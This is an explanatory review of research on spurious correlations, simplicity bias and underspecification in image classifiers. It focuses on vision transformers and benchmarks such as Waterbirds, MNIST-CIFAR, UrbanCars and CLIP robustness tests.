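# Learning diverse features in vision transformers to improve out-of-distribution generalisation

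## Spurious cues, simplicity bias and the parts of a vision transformer

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "bird". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. In most collections of photographs, several properties of a picture correlate with its label. Pictures of birds, for example, contain a bird's shape and often a blue sky. A network can reach high accuracy by using the shape, the background or both, and which it uses cannot be determined from its accuracy on similar photographs. A network that relies on the blue background may mislabel a bird standing on a lawn.

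Research on diverse feature learning aims to make a network learn several such properties instead of just the most convenient one, so that it can still use the others when one stops working. Some of this research concerns the vision transformer, a widely used type of network that cuts an image into small squares and passes information among them through many parallel units. A network that learns more features may still base its predictions on the wrong ones, and the training images may not contain the information needed to identify the right ones.

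### Two cues for one label

Here, a feature is a property of an image that helps to predict its label. In-distribution data come from the same distribution as the training data, which means the photographs were gathered in the same way and have the same mix of subjects and settings. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different distribution, and the change between the two is a distribution shift. A spurious feature predicts the label in training but not after the shift, whereas a robust feature predicts it in both. Whether a feature is spurious or robust depends on the task. A blue background is spurious for recognising birds, but it would be the right feature for sorting pictures into sky and ground.

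Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ a penalty for wrong or unsure predictions. The average penalty does not depend on which feature produced a correct answer.

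Average test accuracy can also hide the problem. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) therefore divided their data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and reported worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group. On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, reached 97.3% average test accuracy after standard training but 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Both networks fitted at least 99.9% of the training images even in their worst group. They had apparently memorised the few training images with unusual combinations without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

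### Underspecification

Suppose every bird in the training set appears against blue sky and no other object does. A model that answers "bird" whenever it finds a bird's shape and one that answers "bird" whenever it finds blue sky would both classify the training set without error. Neither a million more photographs collected in the same way nor a validation set held out from the collection would distinguish the two models, because every bird would still appear against blue sky and no other object would.

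In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) argue that even with infinite training data, a model can reach the best possible in-distribution accuracy and still recognise birds from blue skies alone. A single photograph of a bird on grass would distinguish this model from one that recognises the bird itself. But the training distribution contains no such photograph, so someone has to supply one and label it as a bird.

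The general name for this situation is underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors with about the same error on held-out in-distribution data. This becomes a problem when those predictors behave differently on other data. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, where the most accurate in-distribution predictor has to use the spurious feature. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The surgeons may have known things that the image does not show, in which case a model that ignored the marks would be less accurate on the training distribution. In an underspecified problem, a model that avoids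 the spurious feature can be just as accurate in distribution, but the training objective does not favour it over the others.

Real datasets are rarely as clear-cut as the sky example. In Waterbirds, a small share of the training images show a bird on the "wrong" background. These images provide some evidence in favour of shape, but evidently too little for the ResNet-50 above.

The missing information can come with the training data, as examples from several environments in which the spurious correlation varies, as counterfactual pairs (the same picture with one thing changed), or as a group label on every image. Sagawa and colleagues used group labels to minimise the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, added a strong penalty on large weights, and obtained 84.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The information can also come after training, from a small labelled OOD set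 or from an expert who inspects what each of several candidate models responds to. Teney and colleagues favour this second route, and argue that no architecture or regulariser can fully replace the information. If a designer builds in a bias towards shape and it works well, the information came from the designer's knowledge of the task.

### Simplicity bias

When two rules achieve the same training loss, the learning procedure still returns one of them. Inductive bias is whatever influences this choice, whether it lies in the architecture, the initial weights or the optimiser. In neural networks, an important part of it is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to use the simplest predictive feature and leave others unused. For years researchers mostly considered this beneficial, since simple functions often generalise well. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias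 in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets on which it is harmful.

They first defined the simplicity of a feature by the minimum number of linear pieces that a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy that feature allows. If all negative examples lie to the left of zero along a feature and all positive ones to the right, one cut separates them. If the two classes alternate in five bands, or "slabs", a classifier needs four cuts, and with seven slabs it needs six, so features with more slabs are more complex. All three features determine the label perfectly, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one.

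To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues randomised one set of features at a time, replacing their values with values drawn independently of the label and leaving the rest of the input unchanged. A fall in performance to chance shows that the network depended on those features, while no change shows that it did not use them. They measured performance by AUC, which is 1.0 when the network's outputs rank the two classes perfectly and 0.5 when the ranking is random.

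Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks trained on one linear feature and many five-slab features relied almost entirely on the linear one. Their AUC dropped to about 0.5 when the linear feature was random and stayed at 1.0 when all the slab features were random. Even their raw output scores hardly changed in the second case. The same held for a wide network given 249 complex features and a single simple one. Lack of capacity or data cannot explain this, because the networks learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy when the linear feature was removed.

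An image version, MNIST-CIFAR, joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, and both halves predict the label. Four convolutional networks scored between 0.50 and 0.52 with the digit half randomised and 1.00 with the vehicle half randomised. Yet one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. On data with one linear feature, one three-slab feature and $d-2$ coordinates of noise, training makes the weights on the linear feature roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times larger than those on the slab feature, which barely change from their starting values.

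The bias persisted even when the simple feature was clearly less predictive. In a further experiment, the linear feature allowed only 95% accuracy, while each of 49 seven-slab features allowed 100%. Shah and colleagues searched 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay for each network, and the best networks still relied on the linear feature alone and ended at about 95%. So the bias can reduce accuracy even without distribution shift.

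Simplicity bias may also explain failures on real photographs, but this is a hypothesis, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that spurious features in real data tend to be the simple ones, which is plausible for backgrounds and textures.

One simple remedy is to retrain the network from a new random seed, which changes its initial weights, in the hope that it learns a different feature. Another is an ordinary ensemble, which averages the predictions of several independently trained networks and helps when they make mistakes on different images. Shah and colleagues tested ensembles on data that combined noiseless seven-slab features with a linear feature so noisy that it allowed at most 75% accuracy. Every network relied on the noisy feature and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks stayed at 75%. On a second dataset, where all features were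 five-slabs of equal difficulty, different seeds did lead to different features, and ensembles of five and ten networks improved accuracy by roughly 15% and 20%.

D'Amour and colleagues found, in applications from computer vision to health records, that models differing only in their random seed could behave quite differently on stress tests, which are evaluations designed to probe a particular weakness. Changing the seed seems to affect which cue a model picks from several of similar simplicity, but not to stop it relying on a cue that is much simpler than the rest. Shah and colleagues found that this simplicity bias persisted across three optimisers, four standard activation functions, dropout and different scales of initial weights. It also persisted under adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately perturbed inputs.

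### How general the bias is, and whether it can change

Shah and colleagues' proof covers one narrow kind of data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended it to a broad family in which the features are independent of one another given the label. If exactly one feature separates the classes with a single threshold, a very wide one-hidden-layer network ends up depending only on that feature, even if many others could also separate them (the proof assumes that training converges, along with some technical conditions). They also gave a test that needs no hand-built features. It uses a small set of directions in the input space to build a mixed input, taking the components along those directions from one image and the remaining components from another. If the network's output still matches the first image, and a separate model can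 learn the task from the remaining components alone, then the network has ignored usable information. Models trained on Waterbirds and on Imagenette, a small subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, showed simplicity bias on this test. The test is useful because most other ways of measuring the bias depend on carefully controlled datasets, as *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) points out.

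How simple and how reliable must a spurious cue be to win? *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a toy linear model with two inputs. One is a core feature of strength $\beta_c$ that always agrees with the label, the other a spurious feature of strength $\beta_s$ that agrees with it in a share $\alpha$ of the examples. The spurious feature dominates when

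$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c .$$

The two sides of the condition are proportional to the first gradient step on each weight when both weights start from zero. A spurious cue twice as strong as the core feature therefore gets the larger step once it agrees with the label in more than 75% of the examples. Strength here means the size of the input signal, which is a cruder measure than the number of linear pieces, but the condition shows that a model can learn the spurious cue first even when it is less reliable than the core feature.

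Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, bring in the amount of data. They treat learning as compression: the best model is the one that gives the shortest total description of the labels. Leaving out a term common to all models, the expected cost of model $p$ on $N$ examples is

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model itself and $D(p)$ the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. With few examples the first term dominates and a simple spurious rule is cheapest. The robust rule becomes cheaper only when

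$$N > \frac{L(p_{\text{robust}}) - L(p_{\text{spurious}})}{D(p_{\text{spurious}}) - D(p_{\text{robust}})} .$$

If the two rules predict the training labels equally well, the denominator is zero and no amount of data is enough. This is the earlier argument about birds and skies, with an added bias that selects the simpler rule.

The same reasoning implies that more data can make a network less robust. Some spurious cues are more complex than the robust feature, such as a large collection of arbitrary watermarks that reveal where an image came from. With moderate data, simplicity bias keeps a network from relying on these cues. With enough data, their predictive benefit outweighs their complexity, so the network uses them and robustness falls. In tests on coloured digits with watermarks, Marty and colleagues found that neural networks moved from one feature to the next in the order the theory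 predicts.

Experiments with optimisers also suggest that simplicity bias can protect as well as harm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns features at a more even pace, on digit images that carry a spurious pixel. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the dominant feature and SGD did better. As the pixel grew brighter, the advantage passed to Muon, which learned both features at the same time. Simplicity bias can also do harm when there is no obvious shortcut. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, report that networks can do worse on some groups than on others merely because those groups are harder to learn, even when the data are balanced.

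*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) most directly challenges the idea that gradient descent makes the bias inevitable. It traces the bias largely to the activation function, the nonlinear function inside each unit of a network. This is usually the ReLU, which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Teney and colleagues learned a new activation function for each dataset, using an inner loop to train networks with the function and an outer loop to adjust it for the highest validation accuracy. The learned functions beat ReLUs on tabular data, regression and arithmetic tasks by allowing more complex solutions, but they brought almost no improvement on ordinary image classification. One learned function resembled the GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that vision transformers already use.

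The next experiment used MNIST-CIFAR collages. With ReLUs, the network relied on the digits, and its accuracy on the CIFAR half was at chance. Tuning the activation function for the CIFAR half shifted the network towards that half, and tuning it for the digits shifted the network towards the digits. Accuracy on the CIFAR half still stayed below that of a network trained on unambiguous data, and with long enough training the network went back to relying on the simple features. The tuning used validation images in which only the chosen half predicted the label, so the activation function carried outside information about which feature to use. The experiment therefore shows that the bias can be adjusted, but does not provide a way to adjust it without knowing which feature one wants. This is consistent with the near-optimal result on ordinary image datasets, where the test images come from the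 training distribution and a simple cue works as well as any other.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) works on the weights instead. A weight matrix can be broken down into directions of different strength, and the stronger ones grow faster during training. A method based on this observation trains networks in successive rounds, and the middle layers of networks from later rounds held substantially more information about the CIFAR half. Yunis then tested ensembles of these networks by fitting linear classifiers to their internal features for OOD data, but they did no better than ensembles of networks that differed only in their random seeds.

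### From image to label in a vision transformer

Shah and colleagues did not include transformers in their experiments, but Teney and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that transformers also have a simplicity bias. However, the transformer architecture offers something the tested networks lack, which we can see by following an image through it.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer, until then used mainly for text, to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with patches 16 pixels wide, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of fixed length $D$, called a token. The model adds to each token a learned position embedding, a vector that marks where the patch was in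 the image. It also puts an extra token, the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token belongs to no patch, and its final state serves as the summary of the whole image.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: self-attention, which moves information between tokens, and a small two-layer network (MLP), which processes each token separately. Self-attention consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Write $x$ for the matrix with one token per row. Head $i$ computes

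$$h_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{xW_q^i\,(xW_k^i)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) xW_v^i .$$

Each head has its own learned matrices $W_q^i$, $W_k^i$ and $W_v^i$. The first two turn every token into a query and a key, both vectors of length $d$. The product of queries and keys measures how relevant each token is to every other, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps these scores in a reasonable range. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, which the head uses to average the values $xW_v^i$. Each token therefore receives a mixture of information from the whole image, in proportions that differ between heads. For example, one head might draw mostly on patches around the bird's outline and another on patches of water.

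The layer then sets the outputs of its $H$ heads side by side and multiplies the result by an output projection $W_o$:

$$y = [h_1, \ldots, h_H]\,W_o = \sum_{i=1}^{H} h_i W_o^i ,$$

where $W_o^i$ is the block of rows in $W_o$ that applies to head $i$. The second form is only a rewriting of the first, but it matters a good deal for everything that researchers later do with heads. The output of the attention step is a sum with one term per head.

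Nor does a layer replace the tokens it receives. It adds its result to them. If $z_{\ell-1}$ stands for the tokens entering layer $\ell$, then

$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})), \qquad z_\ell = z'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)),$$

where LN is a normalisation that rescales each token. The final state is therefore a running sum: the original tokens, plus what every attention head in every layer wrote, plus what every MLP wrote. ViT-Base, the smallest of the three models that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, tokens of length 768 and 86 million parameters, so its sum contains 144 terms from attention heads. At the end the model normalises the class token, and a last linear layer, the classification head (no relation to the attention heads), turns it into one score per label.

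Training usually happens in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to classify a large general collection of images, such as ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million images in 21,000 classes. Fine-tuning replaces the classification head with a new one for the target task and continues training on a much smaller dataset. Vision transformers depend on pretraining more than convolutional networks do, because little in their design reflects the two-dimensional layout of images. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images without strong regularisation, they were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable ResNets, but they were more accurate when trained on larger datasets.

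Fine-tuning therefore starts from a network that already has features, which can affect how much it comes to rely on spurious cues. Shah and colleagues tested a related case by starting some networks from weights that already used seven-slab features, then training them on data that also contained a linear feature. The networks came to rely more on the linear feature, but those that started close enough to the slab solution kept some of their dependence on the slabs. A pretrained transformer may likewise start fine-tuning with features for both birds and backgrounds, and the ones it doesn't use may still be present afterwards.

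Attention heads are a natural place to look for separate features because their outputs are summed. Each head selects its own patches and adds its own term, so a researcher can set one term to zero at test time and see how the prediction changes, without retraining. It is much harder to find a removable part that corresponds to "background" in a network whose units all feed into one another at every step. However, later layers take the running sum as their input, so removing a head in an early layer also changes what they compute. Standard training also does not push heads to specialise, so several may carry the same cue, or one may carry two. Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization*, found that robust and spurious features nevertheless tend to fall in different heads of ordinarily trained vision transformers,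 though with considerable overlap.

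## The benchmark shifts and how ordinary vision transformers do on them

If the heads of an ordinary vision transformer already encode partly different cues, a method that adds diversity has to improve on what standard training achieves. Nicolicioiu and colleagues measured this baseline on two image datasets, MNIST-CIFAR and Waterbirds. The creators of each dataset chose one robust and one spurious feature and set how often the two agree, which makes it possible to calculate what a model would score by relying on the spurious feature alone.

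### A digit joined to a vehicle

Each MNIST-CIFAR image is a collage of a handwritten zero or one from MNIST and a car or truck from CIFAR-10. In the original version by Shah and colleagues, each digit always appeared with the same vehicle during training, so nothing in the training images indicated which half defined the label. Nicolicioiu and colleagues made the task somewhat easier by pairing only 90% of the zeros with cars and 90% of the ones with trucks. The vehicle is the label in their version, and the remaining 10% of images provide evidence that it predicts the label better than the digit does.

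A model that uses only the digit would classify 90% of such images correctly. The paper describes the shifted test set in two ways, which imply different scores for this model. According to the appendix, digits and vehicles occur in even combinations at test time, so the digit alone gives 50%. The main text calls the correlation "reversed", and a full-strength reversal would give 10%. The appendix is more specific, so 50% is probably the right baseline. The plain vision transformer reached 56.9%, give or take 4.3 points. If it classified nearly all the matching collages correctly, it must have got about 86% of the mismatched ones wrong.

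*Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) extends the collage to ten classes, each with its own digit and its own kind of CIFAR-10 object, which lowers chance accuracy to 10%. Longer training does not seem to help on these collages. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024), accuracy on the shifted images did not rise late in training, and the network showed signs of losing some of the complex features that its random starting weights had provided.

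### Birds on new backgrounds

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, which comes with an outline of every bird. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a photograph of an ocean, a lake, a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest. Waterbirds are seabirds, such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl, such as mallards; all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each type appear on the matching background.

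| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |

The appendix of Nicolicioiu and colleagues gives the same four counts but appears to swap the two bird types, since Sagawa and colleagues state that the smallest group is 56 waterbirds on land. Models usually do worst on this group, which combines the rarer type of bird with its less common background.

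In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each type appear on each background. Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy for the training distribution by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. A model that classifies by background alone scores 95% on this weighted average, 50% on the unweighted test average, and 0% in the worst group. Random guessing scores 50% on all three, so a worst-group accuracy below 50% means that the model does worse than guessing on at least one group. Misclassifying every waterbird on land would lower the weighted average by only 1.2 points.

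The result of standard training also depends a good deal on its settings. The ResNet-50 that reached 60.0% in the worst group had trained for 300 passes through the data with an ordinary penalty on large weights. Worst-group accuracy was 21.3% with a much stronger penalty and 6.7% after a single pass, although the weighted average stayed above 93% both times. When Sagawa and colleagues searched over the settings and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, standard training reached 63.7%. A gain over standard training is therefore informative only if both methods had the same tuning.

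The tuning uses information about the shift, since the validation set is balanced and the training set is not. Sagawa and colleagues note that in practice a validation set would probably have the same skew as the training data, which would make tuning for the worst group harder and noisier. Nicolicioiu and colleagues also chose their settings by accuracy on OOD validation images. Their plain vision transformer scored 96.6% in distribution and 83.4% out of distribution on Waterbirds. The 83.4% is an average, so it is not comparable with worst-group results.

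The same kind of model relied mostly on the digit in MNIST-CIFAR but largely on the bird in Waterbirds. The spurious correlation is stronger in Waterbirds, so its strength cannot explain this difference. A more likely explanation is that telling a zero from a one is much easier than telling a car from a truck, whereas telling a lake from a forest is closer in difficulty to telling two kinds of bird apart.

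### Transformers against convolutional networks

Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) made an early systematic comparison in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* They took vision transformers of three sizes and three versions of BiT, a family of convolutional networks based on the ResNet, and fine-tuned them on Waterbirds with standard training. Some of the models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and others on the much smaller ImageNet-1k. The transformers pretrained on ImageNet-1k were DeiT models, which have the same architecture as the other transformers but were pretrained with different data augmentation.

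Ghosal and colleagues measured consistency as well as accuracy. They placed each of 11,788 birds on both a water and a land background and counted how often a correct prediction stayed the same when the background changed.

| Model | Pretraining | Parameters (millions) | Average | Worst group | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 86.1 | 96.8% | 89.3% | 93.9% |
| ViT-S/16 | ImageNet-21k | 21.8 | 96.3% | 85.5% | 93.3% |
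| ViT-Ti/16 | ImageNet-21k | 5.6 | 89.5% | 71.7% | 77.6% |
| BiT-M-R50x3 | ImageNet-21k | 211 | 94.9% | 80.5% | 92.9% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | ImageNet-21k | 23.5 | 92.1% | 75.1% | 88.9% |
| DeiT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k | 86.1 | 85.9% | 44.6% | 71.9% |
| DeiT-S/16 | ImageNet-1k | 21.8 | 84.5% | 46.7% | 74.3% |
| BiT-S-R50x3 | ImageNet-1k | 211 | 87.0% | 60.3% | 77.8% |
| BiT-S-R50x1 | ImageNet-1k | 23.5 | 86.3% | 63.5% | 78.7% |

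After pretraining on the larger collection, the base transformer beat a convolutional network more than twice its size by nearly nine points in the worst group. After pretraining on the smaller one the order reversed, and the transformers did worse than a coin toss on their worst group. So the architecture does not provide robustness by itself. Part of the gap between the ViT and DeiT models may come from the different augmentation, but the convolutional networks also lost between 11 and 21 points with the smaller collection. (The averages here appear to be plain averages over the balanced test set, since weighted averages of about 86% would be well below what the background alone provides.)

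The 89.3% is also higher than the 84.6% that Sagawa and colleagues obtained from a ResNet-50 with group labels and a strong penalty on large weights, and close to the 91.4% from their best-tuned version. On Waterbirds, a better starting network can therefore help about as much as knowing the group of every training image. A test of a diversity method needs a baseline that uses the same pretrained network, because otherwise the gain may come from pretraining.

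Ghosal and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to what these models learn from the few training images that contradict the spurious correlation. They removed a growing share of the waterbirds on land and fine-tuned the small transformer and the smallest BiT model on the rest. Both got worse, but the BiT model declined faster and came close to random guessing with 90% of the group removed, leaving about five images. Longer fine-tuning also helped the transformer on the minority images, where its accuracy improved until about the fiftieth pass through the data, although its average test accuracy stopped rising after 30.

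Ghosal and colleagues then looked for a cause in self-attention. In their example images, the patches that received the most attention from every part of the picture were on the bird's beak, claws and plumage. When they allowed each patch to attend only to patches within a certain distance, worst-group accuracy fell steadily as the distance shrank. At a distance of two, the model misclassified every image in the smallest group. They conclude that attention across the whole image makes the model more robust. But the experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because they restricted attention only at test time. A network that had learned to use distant patches would probably do badly without them, whether or not those patches protected it from spurious cues.

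Another test used landscapes without birds. A model that recognises birds should be less confident on these than on Waterbirds images, so its confidence should separate the two. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation, the base transformer scored 91.0 and the largest BiT model 59.0. The transformers also did better on CelebA portraits, with 94.1% in the worst group against 89.8%. But the label there was grey hair instead of the blond hair that Sagawa and colleagues used, and only about 80% of the grey-haired people were men, so these results are not comparable with theirs.

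### Complete correlation

The completely correlated version of Waterbirds has no minority images in its training set, so every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. This makes the task underspecified, as in the example of birds and blue skies. Some other benchmarks are close to this extreme. According to *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), the minority share is 5% in Waterbirds, 0.5% in BFFHQ, a set of faces in which age and gender correlate, and zero in ImageNet-9, which tests reliance on backgrounds.

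*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) compares CLIP's results on the 95% and 100% versions. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and its training pulls the representation of each image towards that of its caption. It can then classify an image without further training by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird". The paper's method makes the image representations insensitive to the background, and its worst-group accuracy was nearly the same at both correlation strengths. Another method, AFR, reached 88.9% at 95% correlation. The comparison includes no AFR result at 100%, presumably because AFR gives more weight to minority images and the 100% version has none. The paper's method doesn't need minority images because its designers already know which cue to remove.

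### Several shortcuts at once

Waterbirds has one deliberate spurious feature, but ordinary photographs may have several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars to test whether a model that stops using one shortcut starts using another. Each image shows a car in the centre and a second object to its right. The label is the type of car, "urban" for sedans and hatchbacks or "country" for trucks and vans. The background can also be urban (an alley, for example) or country (a forest road), and so can the second object (a stop sign or a cow). Each of these two cues matches the label in 95% of the training images, independently of the other, so both match in 90.25% of the images, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%.

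Suppose a model relies on the background alone. It correctly classifies 95% of images from the training distribution, none of those where only the background is unusual, and all of those where only the object is unusual. If a method makes the model rely on the object instead, the last two scores swap. In-distribution accuracy is still 95% and worst-group accuracy is still zero, so the switch affects neither measure. Li and colleagues therefore report three drops in accuracy: for an unusual background, for an unusual object, and for both together.

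Standard training encourages a model to learn both shortcuts. A model that combines them but ignores the car is still right on only 95% of images, because it can do no better than chance when the shortcuts disagree. But when they agree, it can predict the class with near certainty, so the lowest possible average loss falls from about 0.29 bits per image with one shortcut to 0.12 with both.

Li and colleagues found that many methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on another, including some designed to combat shortcuts. They ran the UrbanCars comparison with a ResNet-50, so it does not show how a transformer would respond. It is still a reason to be careful with Waterbirds results, because a model that switched from the background to another unintended cue could look like a success.

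Li and colleagues tested transformers on a shortcut they discovered in ImageNet. Many training images of the class "carton" carry a watermark in Chinese characters, while none of the validation images of that class do. They put a similar watermark on every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. A ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points of accuracy over all classes, while ViT-B/32, a vision transformer trained on the same images and about as accurate on the originals, lost only 8.7. On the carton images, the watermark raised the ResNet's accuracy by 40 points and the transformer's by 34. The transformer had evidently learned the shortcut too, although the watermark disrupted its other predictions much less.

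Pretraining on larger collections reduced the effect but did not remove it. CLIP models based on vision transformers lost 3.6 to 4.9 points overall and gained 12 to 16 on cartons. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a web collection used to train such models, and these images may be the source of the shortcut.

The same tests illustrate the trade-off between shortcuts. Training a ResNet-50 on images with altered textures, a standard remedy for reliance on texture, increased the watermark's effect on cartons from 40 to 52 points. However, the accuracy loss over all classes shrank from 26.7 to 17.3 points, so the model became more dependent on the watermark by one measure and less by the other.

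### Encoders trained on web data

Most current image encoders were trained on far more varied pictures than the ImageNet models, but they still do worse on Waterbirds images that show a bird against an unusual background. OpenAI's released CLIP model, for example, was pretrained on 400 million captioned images. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP's accuracy is 99.1% for landbirds on land and 90.5% for landbirds on water, and 88.3% for waterbirds on water but only 70.1% for waterbirds on land.

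Fine-tuning can worsen the problem, because it exposes the encoder to the skewed data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023) uses text descriptions of the spurious feature to separate it from the classes while fine-tuning CLIP. With a vision transformer as the image encoder, this method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 32% higher than that of standard fine-tuning, with the same average accuracy. Yang and colleagues also found that CLIP had not learned the link between gender and hair colour that misleads models trained on CelebA, so a cue that misleads one kind of model may have little effect on another.

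Researchers usually build robustness tests from images that confuse ImageNet models, which could make CLIP look more robust than it is. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces CounterAnimal, a benchmark that targets cues CLIP has learned. It contains natural photographs of animals, some in their common surroundings and others in unusual but plausible ones. CLIP models with different architectures and pretraining data all did markedly worse on the second set, but Wang and colleagues found that its backgrounds had little influence on ImageNet models. The drop was smaller for larger CLIP models and for those with better pretraining data.

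Two later papers dispute that the background explains the drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) applies a method that separates the animal from its surroundings before classification. If the background caused the drop, this should close the gap between the two sets. The gap hardly changed for two large CLIP-type transformers, staying at about 10% and 6%. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) masks groups of related pixels to see which groups affect a prediction, and attributes much of the error to unusual viewpoints, changes of scale and confusion between similar species. It therefore introduces another benchmark, COVAR, which systematically varies these factors for each object, and tests 18 versions of CLIP on it.

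CLIP's strengths and weaknesses also differ from those of a conventional classifier. *From What to How* (2025) identifies over 220 failure cases in CLIP vision transformers on ImageNet classes. The models resisted spurious visual cues better than linear classifiers, and larger models did better than smaller ones. But the CLIP models were considerably worse with text in the image and with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.

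Results for the newest general-purpose encoders mostly come from variants of ImageNet. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a vision transformer with seven billion parameters, trained on images without labels or captions. Its developers froze the encoder, trained a linear classifier on ImageNet and tested it on several shifted collections. DINOv3 came close to SigLIP 2, a strong encoder trained with captions, on most of them and did best on images artificially corrupted by effects such as noise and blur. On hard collections such as ObjectNet, the best caption-trained encoders had by then overtaken the largest supervised transformer. OOD accuracy has risen, but we cannot tell from these scores which features the encoders use, because the test images differ from the training images in many ways.

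### Traces of the camera

In *Invisible Shortcuts* (August 2026), Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues showed that image encoders pick up invisible traces of how a picture was taken and processed, including the camera model, the aperture and the strength of the JPEG compression. These traces can act as shortcuts for predicting a label because different subjects tend to come from different cameras and settings. In LAION, for example, pictures with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

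Stojnić and colleagues first trained a linear classifier on each frozen encoder to predict an image's processing or camera, which shows whether the encoder's features contain that information. They then tested whether the information interferes with recognition. They gave a test image the same JPEG processing as the stored examples of its own class and different processing from those of all other classes, then reversed the arrangement. The change in accuracy between the two cases measures how much the processing affects the predicted class.

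Stojnić and colleagues found larger effects in models pretrained on ImageNet-21k than in those pretrained on ImageNet-1k, for both vision transformers and convolutional networks. The link between JPEG settings and labels is also stronger in ImageNet-21k, with an association of 0.067 against 0.047 on a scale from zero to one. Both values are small, and the two datasets differ in other respects, so they strengthened the link artificially by assigning a JPEG setting to each ImageNet class and varying the share of images that received it. Models trained with a stronger link depended more on the compression, and when the link was strong, their accuracy on the original test images fell. A similar experiment with captions and camera settings, on three subsets of LAION with 6.4 million images each, gave results in the same direction.

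Ghosal and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21k made transformers much less dependent on the backgrounds in Waterbirds, but the same dataset seems to make encoders more dependent on traces of image processing. More pretraining data can reduce reliance on one kind of cue and increase it on another, depending on what correlates with the labels in that data. DINO-family encoders, which learn without labels or captions, were less sensitive to the traces but still affected by them.

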